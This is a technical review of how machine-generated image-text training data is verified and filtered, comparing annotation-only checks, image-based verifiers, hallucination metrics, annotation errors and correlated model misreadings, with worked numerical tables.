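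For descriptions that should pick out one object, such as "the blanket with the striped pattern", Xiaomi-Lens-0 uses a similar test. A model receives the original image and the description, and must return exactly one box that overlaps sufficiently with the annotated box the description came from. The model sees the image but not the annotated box, which is used to grade its answer. A second check uses the original image and a version in which everything except the target is black to test whether the description is true of the target and of nothing else nearby. This covers a case that the overlap test misses, in which the model finds the right object despite a false detail in the description.

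### What a second filter adds

Developers often run several filters in sequence and keep only the samples that pass all of them. If the filters make their mistakes independently, their false accept rates multiply. The next table uses the invented case in which 20% of samples are wrong. The annotation-only check rejects 5% of correct samples and accepts 52.5% of wrong ones, as in the example where the annotations expose half of the wrong samples. The image-based check rejects 10% of correct samples and accepts 30% of wrong ones.

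| Filter | Wrong samples accepted | Correct samples rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation-only check | 52.5% | 5% | 12.1% |
| Image-based check | 30% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 15.8% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Both, if the annotations expose nothing that the image-based check missed | 30% | 14.5% | 8.1% |

In the last row, the extra filter makes the data slightly worse than the image-based check alone, because it discards more correct samples and catches no new errors. A second filter is worth adding only if it catches errors the first one misses. An annotation-only check is more likely to do so than a second vision-language model, because it uses different information.

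### Format, geometry, image

In *MedGround*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) filter descriptions of medical images in three stages. They start from eight public datasets in which experts marked lesions, cells or organs pixel by pixel. A program turns each marked area into a box and calculates its size, shape and position. A vision-language model then receives the image and this information, picks one or more boxes, and writes a query that should lead a reader to them.

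The first stage rejects output with missing fields or invalid coordinates. In the second, a program checks each query using only the annotations. A query that calls a lesion "large" must refer to an area above a certain size, and one that says "upper left" must refer to a box in that part of the image. Word lists also exclude terms from the wrong field, such as chest anatomy in a photograph of skin. In the third stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the image and the chosen box and checks whether the query describes the box's contents correctly and unambiguously.

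Three trained medical annotators then reviewed the test set, and a sample counted as good if at least two approved it. The table shows the share of test samples left after each stage, for the whole set and for two of the sources.

| | All sources | Fetal ultrasound | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after the format check | 97.6% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Left after the geometric rules | 97.1% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
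| Left after the image-based check | 80.3% | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Share of these that annotators approved | 78% | 84% | 43% |

The figures for the training set are almost the same: 98.3%, 97.8% and 80.9%. The rules remove only about half a percent of the samples, but that is weak evidence of how useful the rules are, because the generator had already received the sizes and positions that they test. Zhang and colleagues also did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without each stage.

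The image-based check removes far more, yet about 22% of what it keeps is bad by the annotators' standard. About 12,500 test samples entered the pipeline. The image-based check removed about 2,100 of them and kept 10,060, of which about 2,200 were bad. Even if every removed sample was bad, the check accepted about 2,200 of 4,300 bad samples, a false accept rate of just over half. In the audit of VisionFoundry, the false accept rate was 3.2%.

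Most failures were ambiguous descriptions. A microscope image may contain dozens of similar cells, and "the small round cell near the top" fits several of them. Because the verifier receives the box marking the intended cell, it can accept a description that fits that cell without checking whether it also fits others. Xiaomi-Lens-0 avoids this bias by making a model find the object from the description alone.

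That solution would work poorly here, though, because current models are bad at finding such objects. Before training on this data, Qwen3-VL-8B located the right target in 9% of the bacteria samples, even though people had confirmed that the descriptions were good. A filter that relied on it would throw away about nine in ten good samples. Where the expert masks cover every cell in the image, a program can instead count the cells that are small and near the top, and reject the description if there is more than one. The rules in MedGround compare the description only with its intended target. Extending them to the other boxes would use the annotations to catch descriptions that fit more than one object, which the image-based check does badly.

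The verifier can also misjudge left and right. On a standard chest X-ray, the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. Zhang and colleagues found that the verifier wrongly rejected some descriptions because it did not apply this convention. For samples that mention a side, the pass rate rose from 88.95% to 97.22% when the prompt included a reminder. This increase does not by itself prove that the verdicts became more accurate, since a reminder could also make the verifier more lenient. A program that works from the box coordinates can have the convention built in once and apply it the same way every time.

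### Text first, then the figure

Li and colleagues built VeriSciQA with a generator that sees no images. From 44,345 papers, they collected the paragraphs that refer to a figure. A text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, broke these paragraphs into 680,877 claims about the figures and turned the usable ones into 261,116 questions with answers. GPT-4o, which saw the figures, added three wrong options to each question.

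Li and colleagues let only the verifier see the image because a generator and a verifier looking at the same figure "can share correlated hallucinations". Hiding the image from the generator rather than the verifier keeps it available for the final decision.

Two filters work without the figure. The first keeps a question only if DeepSeek-V3 chooses the intended option after reading the source paragraph. This is an annotation-only check in which the paragraph is the annotation. The second gives a model the question, the options and the caption, and removes the question if the model answers correctly, since a question that can be answered without the figure does not teach a model to read figures. An image-based check would never remove such questions, because a verifier that can answer them without the figure can also answer them with it.

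The last filter gives the figure, caption and question to o4-mini, which answers three times without being told the intended option. The pipeline keeps the pair if at least two of the answers are right. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 20,272 pairs from each step and compared its average score on scientific figure benchmarks with that of the untrained model.

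| Step | Pairs left | Share removed at this step | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation | 261,116 | – | −0.37 points |
| After the two text filters | 55,372 | 78.8% | +0.24 points |
| After the image filter | 20,272 | 63.4% | +2.05 points |

Most of the improvement came with the image filter. But the experiment had no version with the image filter alone, so it does not show whether the text filters contributed to the final result. It also tests the two text filters only together, though they do quite different jobs.

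In a review of rejected pairs, 36 of the 50 that failed the comparison with the paragraph were rightly rejected, as were 33 of the 50 whose questions a model answered without the figure. Some questions that needed the figure were rejected because a model guessed correctly. Two models try each question in turn without the figure, and the question is rejected if either answers correctly. If both guessed at random among four options, only 56% of the questions that need the figure would survive.

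Of 50 pairs that failed the image filter, 41 were bad. In 25 the question or answer did not match the figure, and in 16 it needed information that the figure and caption do not contain. At that rate, about 28,800 of the 35,100 pairs that the filter removed were bad. That is roughly half of the 55,372 pairs that had passed the text filters, even though a model had confirmed every one of them against its source paragraph. In most of the mismatched pairs DeepSeek-V3 had invented details, but in some the paper's text misdescribed the figure, so a check against that text could only confirm the mistake.

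The image filter also discarded about 6,300 good pairs by the same estimate. Since it kept at most 20,272 good ones, its false reject rate was at least 24%. That is a high rate, but Li and colleagues could replace the lost pairs because they had used only a small part of the roughly 572,000 papers available to them. A developer with only a few thousand medical images would not have that option.

The text filters save money, whatever their effect on quality. Because they run first, o4-mini answers only 55,372 questions three times each, or about 8 calls for every pair in the final dataset. If the image filter ran on everything, it would need about 39 calls per final pair.

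### When a program is enough

Some generated text contains values that a program can compare with the annotations. The generator for *MMR-AD* writes a rationale about a product photograph and ends with a structured answer that states whether there is a defect and, if so, gives a box and a label for each one. A program accepts the answer for a defective product only if it has the same number of boxes as the annotations and each box matches an annotated one. To match, the boxes must have an overlap above 0.9, and a small text-comparison model must rate the labels' similarity in meaning above 0.6.

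The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 100-by-100-pixel box moves 5 pixels to one side, the overlap is 9,500 / 10,500, or 0.905, which passes. A 6-pixel shift gives 0.887, which fails. A box around a defect 20 pixels wide can shift by only one pixel and still pass.

Few vision-language models could locate a scratch that precisely, but the generator can because its hints include the true coordinates. Passing the rule therefore mainly shows that the generator copied its hints correctly. The rule does not check the rationale, which might describe a dent where there is a crack and still end with the right box. The developers hired annotators to remove rationales that did not fit the final answer, so the program replaced a model only for checking the structured part, and people checked the prose.

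A program can also check freely worded questions if something translates them into operations on the annotations. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROVE, a benchmark that uses scene graphs built from very detailed captions. A language model writes each question and answer together with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. For "How many cups are in the kitchen?", the program would count the nodes labeled "cup". If the count differs from the proposed answer, the question-answer pair fails.

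Running the program catches errors in counting or in following a chain of relations, and gives the same verdict every time. It cannot catch a mistake in the graph. The program may also test the wrong thing, for example by counting every cup in the graph when the question asks only about those on the counter. Programs are most reliable for numbers, positions, sizes and fixed labels. They are little use for a claim such as "she is reaching for the kettle", unless an annotator recorded the action in a form the program can look up.

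### Separating facts from inferences

A rationale usually contains both descriptions and conclusions, and checking each takes different evidence. The verifier needs the photograph to check the claim "there are two bicycles". A clear view of the bicycles does not help it check "so this is a bicycle shop", but a label for the place would settle that claim.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, apply this division to safety guards, which are models that decide whether an image with accompanying text is harmful and explain why. A language model first leaves out the explanation's opinions and hypotheticals and splits its descriptive statements into single claims about objects, attributes and relations. A verifier then compares each claim with the image. The visual score is the share of claims that the image supports.

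A separate judge checks the explanation's conclusion. It assigns the explanation's stated reason for harm to one of the dataset's categories, and the method compares that category with the one human annotators assigned. This step needs only the explanation and the label, so a text-only model could do it. Wang and colleagues count three kinds of error: calling harmless content harmful, missing harm, and recognising harm but giving the wrong reason, such as naming the wrong target. The attribution score is one minus the average of the three error rates. They calculate it only for explanations that passed the visual check, so that a misread image does not also count as a faulty conclusion.

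The method measures existing guards and does not filter training data, but its results show what a filter based on the final answer would miss. On MAMI, one of the four datasets, a 32-billion-parameter model classified 69.3% of the cases correctly when it explained its decision directly. With DeepEyes, which lets the model zoom in on parts of the image, accuracy rose to 82.8%, but the visual score fell from 80.6 to 74.1 and the attribution score from 89.4 to 79.1. A filter that compared only the final verdict with the label would keep more of the DeepEyes explanations than of the direct ones, although a larger share of their visual claims was unsupported.

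## What annotations leave out or get wrong

An annotation-only check relies on the annotations being correct and covering the claims in the text. Annotators overlook small or half-hidden objects, rarely record colours or actions, and sometimes choose the wrong label. A verifier cannot correct for these gaps and errors, even if it reads the annotations perfectly.

### Accepting or rejecting uncovered claims

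Developers disagree about whether to accept a claim that the annotations neither confirm nor contradict (the lenient rule) or reject it (the strict rule). The corrected kitchen sentence was rejected under the strict rule.

Under the lenient rule, the false accept rate is 1 − cd, where c is the share of wrong samples that the annotations could expose and d is the share of those that the verifier detects. If c = 0.6 and d = 0.9, the verifier accepts 46% of wrong samples.

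Under the strict rule, a correct text passes only if the annotations cover every claim in it. If a text has n claims and the annotations cover each one with probability k, then

**share of correct texts that pass = kⁿ**

With ten claims and k at 0.95, only 60% of correct texts pass. With twenty claims, 36% do.

This formula assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that whether the annotations cover one claim doesn't affect the chance that they cover another. Real gaps tend to cluster. If an annotator recorded no colours, every colour claim about that image is uncovered. With the same average coverage of 95%, the share of ten-claim texts that pass could be as low as 50% if no text has more than one gap, or as high as 95% if all the gaps fall in the same few texts.

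The next table applies both rules to 1,000 hypothetical texts of ten claims each, 200 of which contain one false claim. It assumes that the annotations cover true and false claims at the same rate, and that the verifier detects 90% of the covered errors and never rejects a covered true claim.

| Claims covered | Lenient rule: texts kept | Lenient rule: errors left | Strict rule: texts kept | Strict rule: errors left |
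|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 892 | 10.3% | 5 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 856 | 6.5% | 88 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 829 | 3.5% | 491 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 822 | 2.7% | 742 | 2.4% |

The error share under the strict rule stays the same because both correct and wrong texts need full coverage to pass. At 95% coverage, switching from the lenient rule to the strict one removes 17 more wrong texts but also 321 more correct ones. At 60% coverage, the strict rule leaves almost nothing to train on. It is therefore practical only when annotations are nearly complete, and then the lenient rule does almost as well.

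### Objects missing from the list

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, a metric that measures hallucinations by comparing the objects in a caption with COCO's annotations. A program matches the caption's words to COCO's 80 object categories using a list of synonyms. It then looks for each object in the labels of the outlined objects and in the captions that people wrote for the same image.

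CHAIR needs both sources because each has gaps. People say "table" for a coffee table, but COCO's only table category is "dining table", so the labels alone would make a correct word look wrong. The human captions, in turn, leave out many objects that the labels include. The metric has two versions, one for objects and one for sentences:

**CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned**

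**CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences**

In effect, CHAIR applies the strict rule within the 80 categories and the lenient rule outside them. If a caption mentions a cup that the annotators missed, CHAIR counts it as a hallucination. It does not count an invented kettle, because COCO has no kettle category. *THRONE* (2024) adds that CHAIR does not measure what a caption leaves out, so a short, incomplete caption can get a good score.

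*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed word list with a language model, which extracts objects from the caption and from the human reference captions. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference objects. A second model rates how similar two object names are in meaning, and an algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects to maximise total similarity. The caption's score is that of its worst-matched object. ALOHa does not penalise objects that a caption marks as uncertain ("possibly a Frisbee"), and for "a fork or knife" it requires only one of them to be present.

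The table shows how often each metric pointed to the right object in captions with a known hallucination.

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| COCO images, hallucinations labelled by experts | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| COCO images, one COCO object swapped for a similar one | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| Images with objects beyond COCO's categories, one object swapped | 14.4% | 45.2% |

CHAIR outperforms ALOHa only in the second test, where every error is a word on CHAIR's list. ALOHa does better in the first test but still finds only one in five hallucinations, partly because those captions also contain wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric checks.

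ALOHa extends the strict rule to every kind of object, which makes it more dependent on the references. If no reference caption mentions a vase and the detector misses it, a caption that correctly mentions it gets a low score. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that the references must cover the important details, and that with poor references ALOHa does worse than metrics that compare the caption directly with the image.

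### How many flagged objects are really there

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) measured how often CHAIR is wrong about a recent model's captions. Qwen3-VL-8B described 500 COCO photographs, and CHAIR flagged 440 objects as hallucinated. Simple language rules removed 127 of these because the word did not name an object that the caption claimed was present. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the other 313 twice from the images, without seeing the annotations.

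| Finding | Objects | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| The word names no object, as in "an orange cat" or "seated" | 127 | 29% |
| The noun has another meaning, as in "vessel sink" counted as a boat | 114 | 26% |
| The object is in the image | 33 | 8% |
| The object is a borderline case of its category | 41 | 9% |
| Absent in both passes | 58 | 13% |
| Absent in only one pass | 41 | 9% |
| Unclear, or the two passes disagreed in another way | 26 | 6% |

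The judge confirmed only 58 of the 440 as hallucinations in both passes. More than half of the 440 came from misread words, which a language model reading the whole sentence could mostly avoid. The 33 objects that were in the image would remain a problem for any annotation-only check under the strict rule, as would many of the 41 borderline cases. Without the misread words and the cases that had no consistent verdict, 132 objects remain, of which 74 (56%) are annotation gaps or borderline cases.

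These verdicts come from a model, but two controls support them. The judge did not call any of 35 annotated objects absent in both passes. A second model rechecked 60 cases and agreed with the judge about whether the object was absent in 54 of them.

An object that COCO's annotators did not list is usually absent, so the 56% may seem surprising. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels behind POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a COCO photograph. Of the answers that were "no" according to the annotations, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. For objects picked at random, only 0.3% were wrong.

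A captioning model is more likely to mention an object that is present than one that is absent. Suppose that 2% of unlisted objects are in fact present, and that the model mentions 80% of present objects and 1% of absent ones. Out of 1,000 unlisted objects, it mentions 16 of the 20 that are present and about 10 of the 980 that are absent, so 62% of the unlisted objects it mentions are really there. As generators become more accurate, a missing annotation becomes weaker evidence against their claims, and the strict rule becomes less suitable.

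The lenient rule misses invented objects that are not on the list. Wang and Lai measured this on 500 images from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark with its own object list. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 312 objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions as invented on both of two passes, and 153 of them (49%) were not on the list. A check limited to the list could therefore catch at most about half of the invented objects, even before counting wrong colours, numbers and relations.

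Using the check to correct text can also replace errors it detects with errors it can't. Wang and Lai's method stops the model when it mentions an object whose presence it would deny if asked separately, and makes it continue with other words. When they applied this only to words on AMBER's list, the invented objects on the list fell from 159 to zero, but those outside it rose from 153 to 210. A pipeline that sends failed drafts back to the generator could have a similar effect, because a draft can pass once an error the annotations cover is replaced with one they don't.

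### Using references for what they contain

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train captioning models by rewarding good captions, and score the results with a judge that receives the image and a reference caption. They instruct the judge, "do not reject a claim only because it is not mentioned" in the reference. The judge uses the image as the main evidence and counts a claim as correct if it is visible there or supported by clear signs, such as puddles for a wet road.

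The judge also breaks the reference caption into claims and measures how many of them the generated caption includes. This measure uses only what the reference contains, so gaps in the reference don't penalize a more detailed caption. Without an image, however, the instruction amounts to the lenient rule, because the judge has no other way to test the extra claims.

Reference answers also seldom include every acceptable wording. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had a text-only model review answers that standard scoring programs had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs, the model accepted 28–48% of these answers, depending on which model had produced them. On machine-written questions about charts, it accepted no more than 4%. A text-only verifier can therefore avoid many of the false rejections caused by comparing strings.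 But the reviewing model did not see the images, so some of the answers it accepted may be wrong.

### Errors in the annotations

A wrong annotation does more damage than a missing one if the generator and the verifier both use it. Suppose an annotator labelled a scooter "motorcycle", and the pipeline gives that label to the generator as a hint. The generator writes "a motorcycle by the kerb", the verifier finds "motorcycle" in the annotations, and the sentence passes. If the generator relies on the image instead and writes "scooter", the verifier rejects the correct sentence.

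Filtering against annotations makes the data worse when the generator has corrected a wrong label. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the generator corrects half of them. Before filtering, 5% of the texts are wrong. The verifier keeps all of these and discards the 5% in which the generator corrected the label, so the share of wrong texts rises to 5.3%.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four well-known datasets to measure such errors. Several people marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 voted on the class of each object. The table gives the errors in the original annotations as a percentage of the original number of boxes. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, and Pascal VOC, like COCO, contains everyday photographs.

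| Dataset | Missing objects | Misplaced boxes | Wrong classes | Missing objects, large and clear ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The last column includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the voters agreed on with a probability of 80% or more. The large difference from the first column shows that most of the missing objects are small or hard to identify. Some are also missing because the annotation rules differed. The new annotators marked individual objects in crowds and in areas that the original annotators had deliberately skipped. Experts who reviewed a sample of COCO images found that the original annotations missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%.

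Missing boxes affect counts even under the lenient rule. If a photograph shows five people and the annotator boxed four, the annotations seem to contradict the correct statement "five people". If 13.1% of objects were missing at random, only about half of the images with five objects of one kind would have all five boxed. The misses are concentrated in crowded scenes, so small counts are probably more reliable than this. A developer could reject a count only when it is lower than the number of boxes, since a correct count should include every boxed object and may include others the annotator missed.

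If an annotated box is misplaced, a rule that requires a close match can reject an accurate box. For example, the program in MMR-AD accepts a box only if its overlap with the annotated one is above 0.9, so it would reject some accurate boxes if MMR-AD's annotations were as imprecise as COCO's.

Wrong classes are rare in the table, but Neuhaus and Hein found more of them in COCO. Where the annotations answer a POPE question with "yes", 9.3% of the answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Typical errors were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. The two studies count different things. Penquitt and colleagues count a wrong class only if the object belongs to another category in the dataset, and COCO has no category for scooters or parsley. POPE also uses three objects from each image, so common, easily recognised objects such as people carry less weight than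 in a count of all boxes.

Labels for whole images have similar problems. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) re-annotated the validation images of ImageNet, where each image has one of 1,000 labels. They found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that 33.3% of the images needed more than one. A verifier that treats the single label as a complete description would therefore reject many correct statements about objects the label omits.

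Annotation errors also concentrate among the samples that models get wrong, where developers often look for useful data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels (range 30% to 49%) are wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models repeatedly fail to classify. A developer who keeps only the questions that current models get wrong may keep annotation errors along with hard questions.

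Reference answers also need repair. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reviewed InfoSeek, whose questions combine a photograph with outside knowledge, and kept 81.7% of its 71,335 questions after filtering and repair. Two annotators who were given the right evidence answered a sample of the repaired questions with 91.5% accuracy.

Benchmarks can tolerate such errors better than filters can. *CONCOR* (2026) removed 10% or 20% of the object annotations from 200 COCO images and found that its ranking of methods did not change. Penquitt and colleagues also report largely stable rankings after their corrections, although the scores changed. Rankings are based on scores averaged over many images, and an error that affects every model alike does not change their order. A filter judges each sample separately, so any annotation error can cause it to keep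 a bad sample or remove a good one.

### Right answers with invented reasons

More complete annotations would reduce the problems described above, but they do not help if the verifier compares only a rationale's final answer with the reference answer. A model can generate a rationale that describes things not in the image and still reaches that answer.

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples of correct answers based on visual details that are not in the image, and of faithful descriptions followed by a wrong answer. A filter that checks only final answers keeps the invented details and discards the faithful descriptions. Developers still use this filter to improve reasoning. *ProSR* (2026), for example, keeps only rationales with the right answer, with the stated aim of removing unfaithful reasoning. It also requires at least 4% of a rationale's words to be spatial expressions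 such as "left" or "behind", which ensures that the rationale mentions positions but not that those positions are right.

Guessing weakens the filter further. If a pipeline makes sixteen attempts at a four-option question and keeps those with the right answer, random guessing alone will produce at least one rationale to keep 99% of the time, even if the model cannot see what the question is about. Answers that are hard to guess, such as long numbers, reduce this risk.

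A generator that is given the answer in advance doesn't even have to guess. In *OmniVL-Guard*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the result hindsight bias, where models "rationalize answers backward rather than performing genuine deduction". Their project trains a model to detect manipulated text, images and videos, and to find the manipulated part. When they tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Seed 1.6 on this task, the models correctly judged whether something was manipulated 73–75% of the time, but scored only 19–21 out of 100 on locating the change in an image. If such a model is told that a portrait is fake, it can easily write that the shadow under the chin falls the wrong way, whether or not it does. Checking its answer against the label "fake" would confirm the conclusion but wouldn't catch a false claim about the shadow.

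To limit this bias, OmniVL-Guard first has the three models write rationales for a small set of samples without giving them the answers. It keeps the rationales with the right answer and consistent reasoning, about 6,700, and trains a smaller model on them, which then writes more over three rounds. For samples that are still too hard, the pipeline gives a model the answer. A second model rewrites the rationale as if the answer were unknown, and a third evaluates it. These samples make up about 15% of the 73,000 rationales, or roughly 11,000.

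The rewriting removes signs that the writer knew the answer, but it adds no evidence that the rationale describes the image, and it may make invented reasons harder to spot. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, has a similar fallback. If none of sixteen attempts is correct, the generator receives the reference solution or answer and tries again. In both projects, the hardest samples are the most likely to have reasons that the model worked out backward from the answer.

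The wording of a rationale sometimes reveals the bias. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used keywords to search 10,000 text-only rationales for reasoning that starts from the label, and found about 50. The real number may be much higher, because a keyword search finds only rationales that openly refer to the label.

Comparing every step with detailed annotations would expose some invented details, such as an object in the wrong place, but not a rationale that lists true facts and then states the supplied answer without showing how it follows from them.

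### Questions that do not need the image

A question can also have a correct answer, agree with every annotation, and still teach a model nothing about images. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own data, described in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. They had ten-second overhead videos of traffic, each labelled with what one road user does, such as turning or changing lanes. Gemini 2.5 turned the label into a question and answer, then wrote three wrong options. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on these questions and tested it with the video blanked out.

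A second version of the data, made for comparison, used the correct answers to questions about other videos as its wrong options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test | Wrong options written by Gemini | Wrong options taken from other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, with video | 93.8% | 75.7% |
| Trained model, video blanked | 91.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without training, no video | 38.1% | 20.0% |

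The figures for blanked video cover only questions that do not offer "agent not visible" as an option. On these questions, the model trained on the first version was almost as accurate without the video as it was overall with the video. Gemini had written the true answer from the label and made up the other options, and the model had learned to recognise the true answer by its wording. When the wrong options came from other videos instead, this cue disappeared and accuracy without video fell to near chance.

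An annotation-only check would have approved every question in the first version, because the correct answers came directly from the labels. Giving the verifier the video would not have helped, because the cue is a pattern across thousands of questions, and a verifier that checks one question at a time cannot detect it.

*ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes questions about small details, such as the colour of a distant runner's shoes. Like VeriSciQA, it asks models each question without the image, but it makes the test less sensitive to lucky guesses. Each model answers ten times, and the pipeline discards a question if every model answers correctly more often than a set threshold.

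The blind test in ZoomGain, however, cannot detect cues in the wrong options, because the pipeline writes them only after the test. It also uses models that have not been trained on the new questions. In the driving data, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 38.1% of the questions correctly without the video, so a filter based on its answers would have kept most of them. Kulgod and colleagues saw the size of the problem only when they trained a model on the data and blanked the video. Developers can do the same with a small model before they use a dataset to train a larger one.

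### Errors caught and missed

The table assumes the lenient rule, a verifier that reads accurately, and annotations that are correct except where stated.

| Error in the generated sample | Annotation-only check | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer that contradicts the reference answer | Caught | The reference must allow for different wordings |
| Invented object | Depends on coverage | The object list must be complete for that kind of object |
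| Wrong colour or other attribute | Depends on coverage | An annotator must have recorded the attribute |
| Wrong count | Depends on coverage | Every object of that kind needs a box, or correct counts fail too |
| Wrong position | Depends on coverage | Both objects need accurate boxes |
| Wrong action or relation | Depends on coverage | Boxes alone are seldom enough |
| Statement that repeats a wrong annotation | Missed | The verifier treats the annotation as ground truth |
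| Invented visual step before a correct answer | Missed if the verifier checks only the answer, otherwise depends on coverage | The annotations must cover the step |
| True facts that do not lead to the given answer | Missed | The verifier must judge the reasoning as well as the facts |
| Question that a model can answer without the image | Missed | A blind test can find some of these, and training a model without images can reveal more |

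## Whether hiding the image makes the check more reliable

Developers hide the image partly so that the verifier cannot repeat the generator's misreading of it. The benefit depends on how often two models misread the same images. The verifier still receives the generated text, so it can still agree with a statement simply because the prompt contains it.

### Shared misreadings

Suppose the generator and the verifier each misread a share p of the images, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that both models always fail on the same images. Then

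**share of images that both misread = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If p is 20%, both models misread 4% of the images when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the verifier repeats 60% of the generator's errors instead of 20%. The table assumes that the verifier accepts a sample whenever both models read the image correctly or both misread it.

| Correlation | Both misread | Generator's errors repeated | Correct samples rejected | Errors left after filtering |
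|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 0.53 | 12.5% | 62% | 9% | 14.7% |
| 0.67 | 14.7% | 74% | 7% | 16.5% |

These figures also show how good the annotations must be for hiding the image to help. To match the image-based check's false accept rate, an annotation-only check has to catch 40% of the wrong samples if the correlation is 0.5, and 80% if the errors are independent.

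The last two rows use correlations that Bugaud (2026) measured in *Hidden Clones* among 17 vision-language models answering about 20,000 questions on photographs. The average correlation was 0.67 between models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen, and 0.53 between models from different families. Picking a verifier from another family would therefore reduce the share of repeated errors only from 74% to 62%.

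The true share is probably lower, because two wrong models may give different answers, and a verifier that compares answers would then reject the sample. Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers also raise the measured correlation, since they make unrelated models fail together without any shared misreading. The correlation also depends on the task. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between models with different architectures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, where many errors probably come from gaps in subject knowledge.

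Independently trained models sometimes give the same wrong answer with high confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six samples on which three such models did this. The samples were chosen because all three models failed on them, so they don't show how often this happens.

Misreadings also account for only some of the faulty questions. Li and colleagues, who built VeriSciQA, audited 100 questions from ArXivQA, an earlier machine-written dataset about scientific figures, and found 37 faulty ones. In 19, the question or answer did not match the figure, and in 7 the generator mistook the type of figure, for example by treating a plot as a photograph. The other 11 needed no figure or needed knowledge from elsewhere in the paper, and hiding the figure from the verifier would not help catch them.

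### Agreement with the text

Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tested a verifier's tendency to agree. In Kumar's pipeline, a language model answers questions about a video from machine-written captions of its frames and cites a time in the video for each claim. A verifier then checks each claim against the cited frame. The test used 40 claims about one ten-minute animated film. Fourteen of them answered questions with a false premise, such as what colour the car is when the film has no car.

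| Verifier | Evidence it receives | Claims flagged, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, asked whether the image supports the claim | The frame | 0 |
| Text model with a strict prompt | A new caption of the frame | 40 |
| The same text model with a lenient prompt | A new caption of the frame | 0 |
| Small model trained to compare statements | A new caption of the frame | 12 |

In the first design, the vision-language model confirmed that the car was blue even though the frame it was given contained no car. Its stated reasons only repeated the claims.

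Kumar then had the vision-language model caption the frame without giving it the claim, and gave the caption and the claim to a text model with 3 billion parameters. Hiding the image from this judge was not enough to make its verdicts useful. With the strict prompt, it rejected a claim about a squirrel because the caption contained "squirrel character", and with the lenient prompt, it accepted every claim.

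The final design kept the new captions but replaced the judge with a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. This model takes up 552 MB, about a third of the size of the text model it replaced. It flagged 11 of the 14 claims with a false premise, none of the 19 claims about ordinary facts, and 1 of the 7 about the beginning or end of the film. The three false-premise claims that it passed turned out to be true statements that avoided the premise. (A summary table in the paper gives a flag rate of 68% for this design, which conflicts with these counts.)

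Of the 11 flagged claims, 4 contradicted the caption. The other 7 were unsupported but not contradicted, because a caption describing a squirrel in a tree does not rule out a car. The lenient rule would have missed most of the invented claims. Kumar could use the strict rule because each claim, unlike the details in a long caption, was supposed to describe the main content of its frame.

However, the check used machine-written captions rather than human annotations, and the model that wrote them had also captioned the frames from which the claims came. If it mistook a rabbit for a squirrel the first time, it would probably do so again, and the claim would pass. The experiment therefore shows a way to stop a verifier from simply agreeing, but it does not test whether text protects against shared misreadings. It also covers only one film and very small models.

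Larger models can also make little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gave six vision-language models a question about an image and two answers, and compared each model's choice with the one people preferred. Removing the image lowered accuracy by at most 4 points across two test sets, and raised it slightly in two cases. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one set and from 61.1% to 57.9% on the other.

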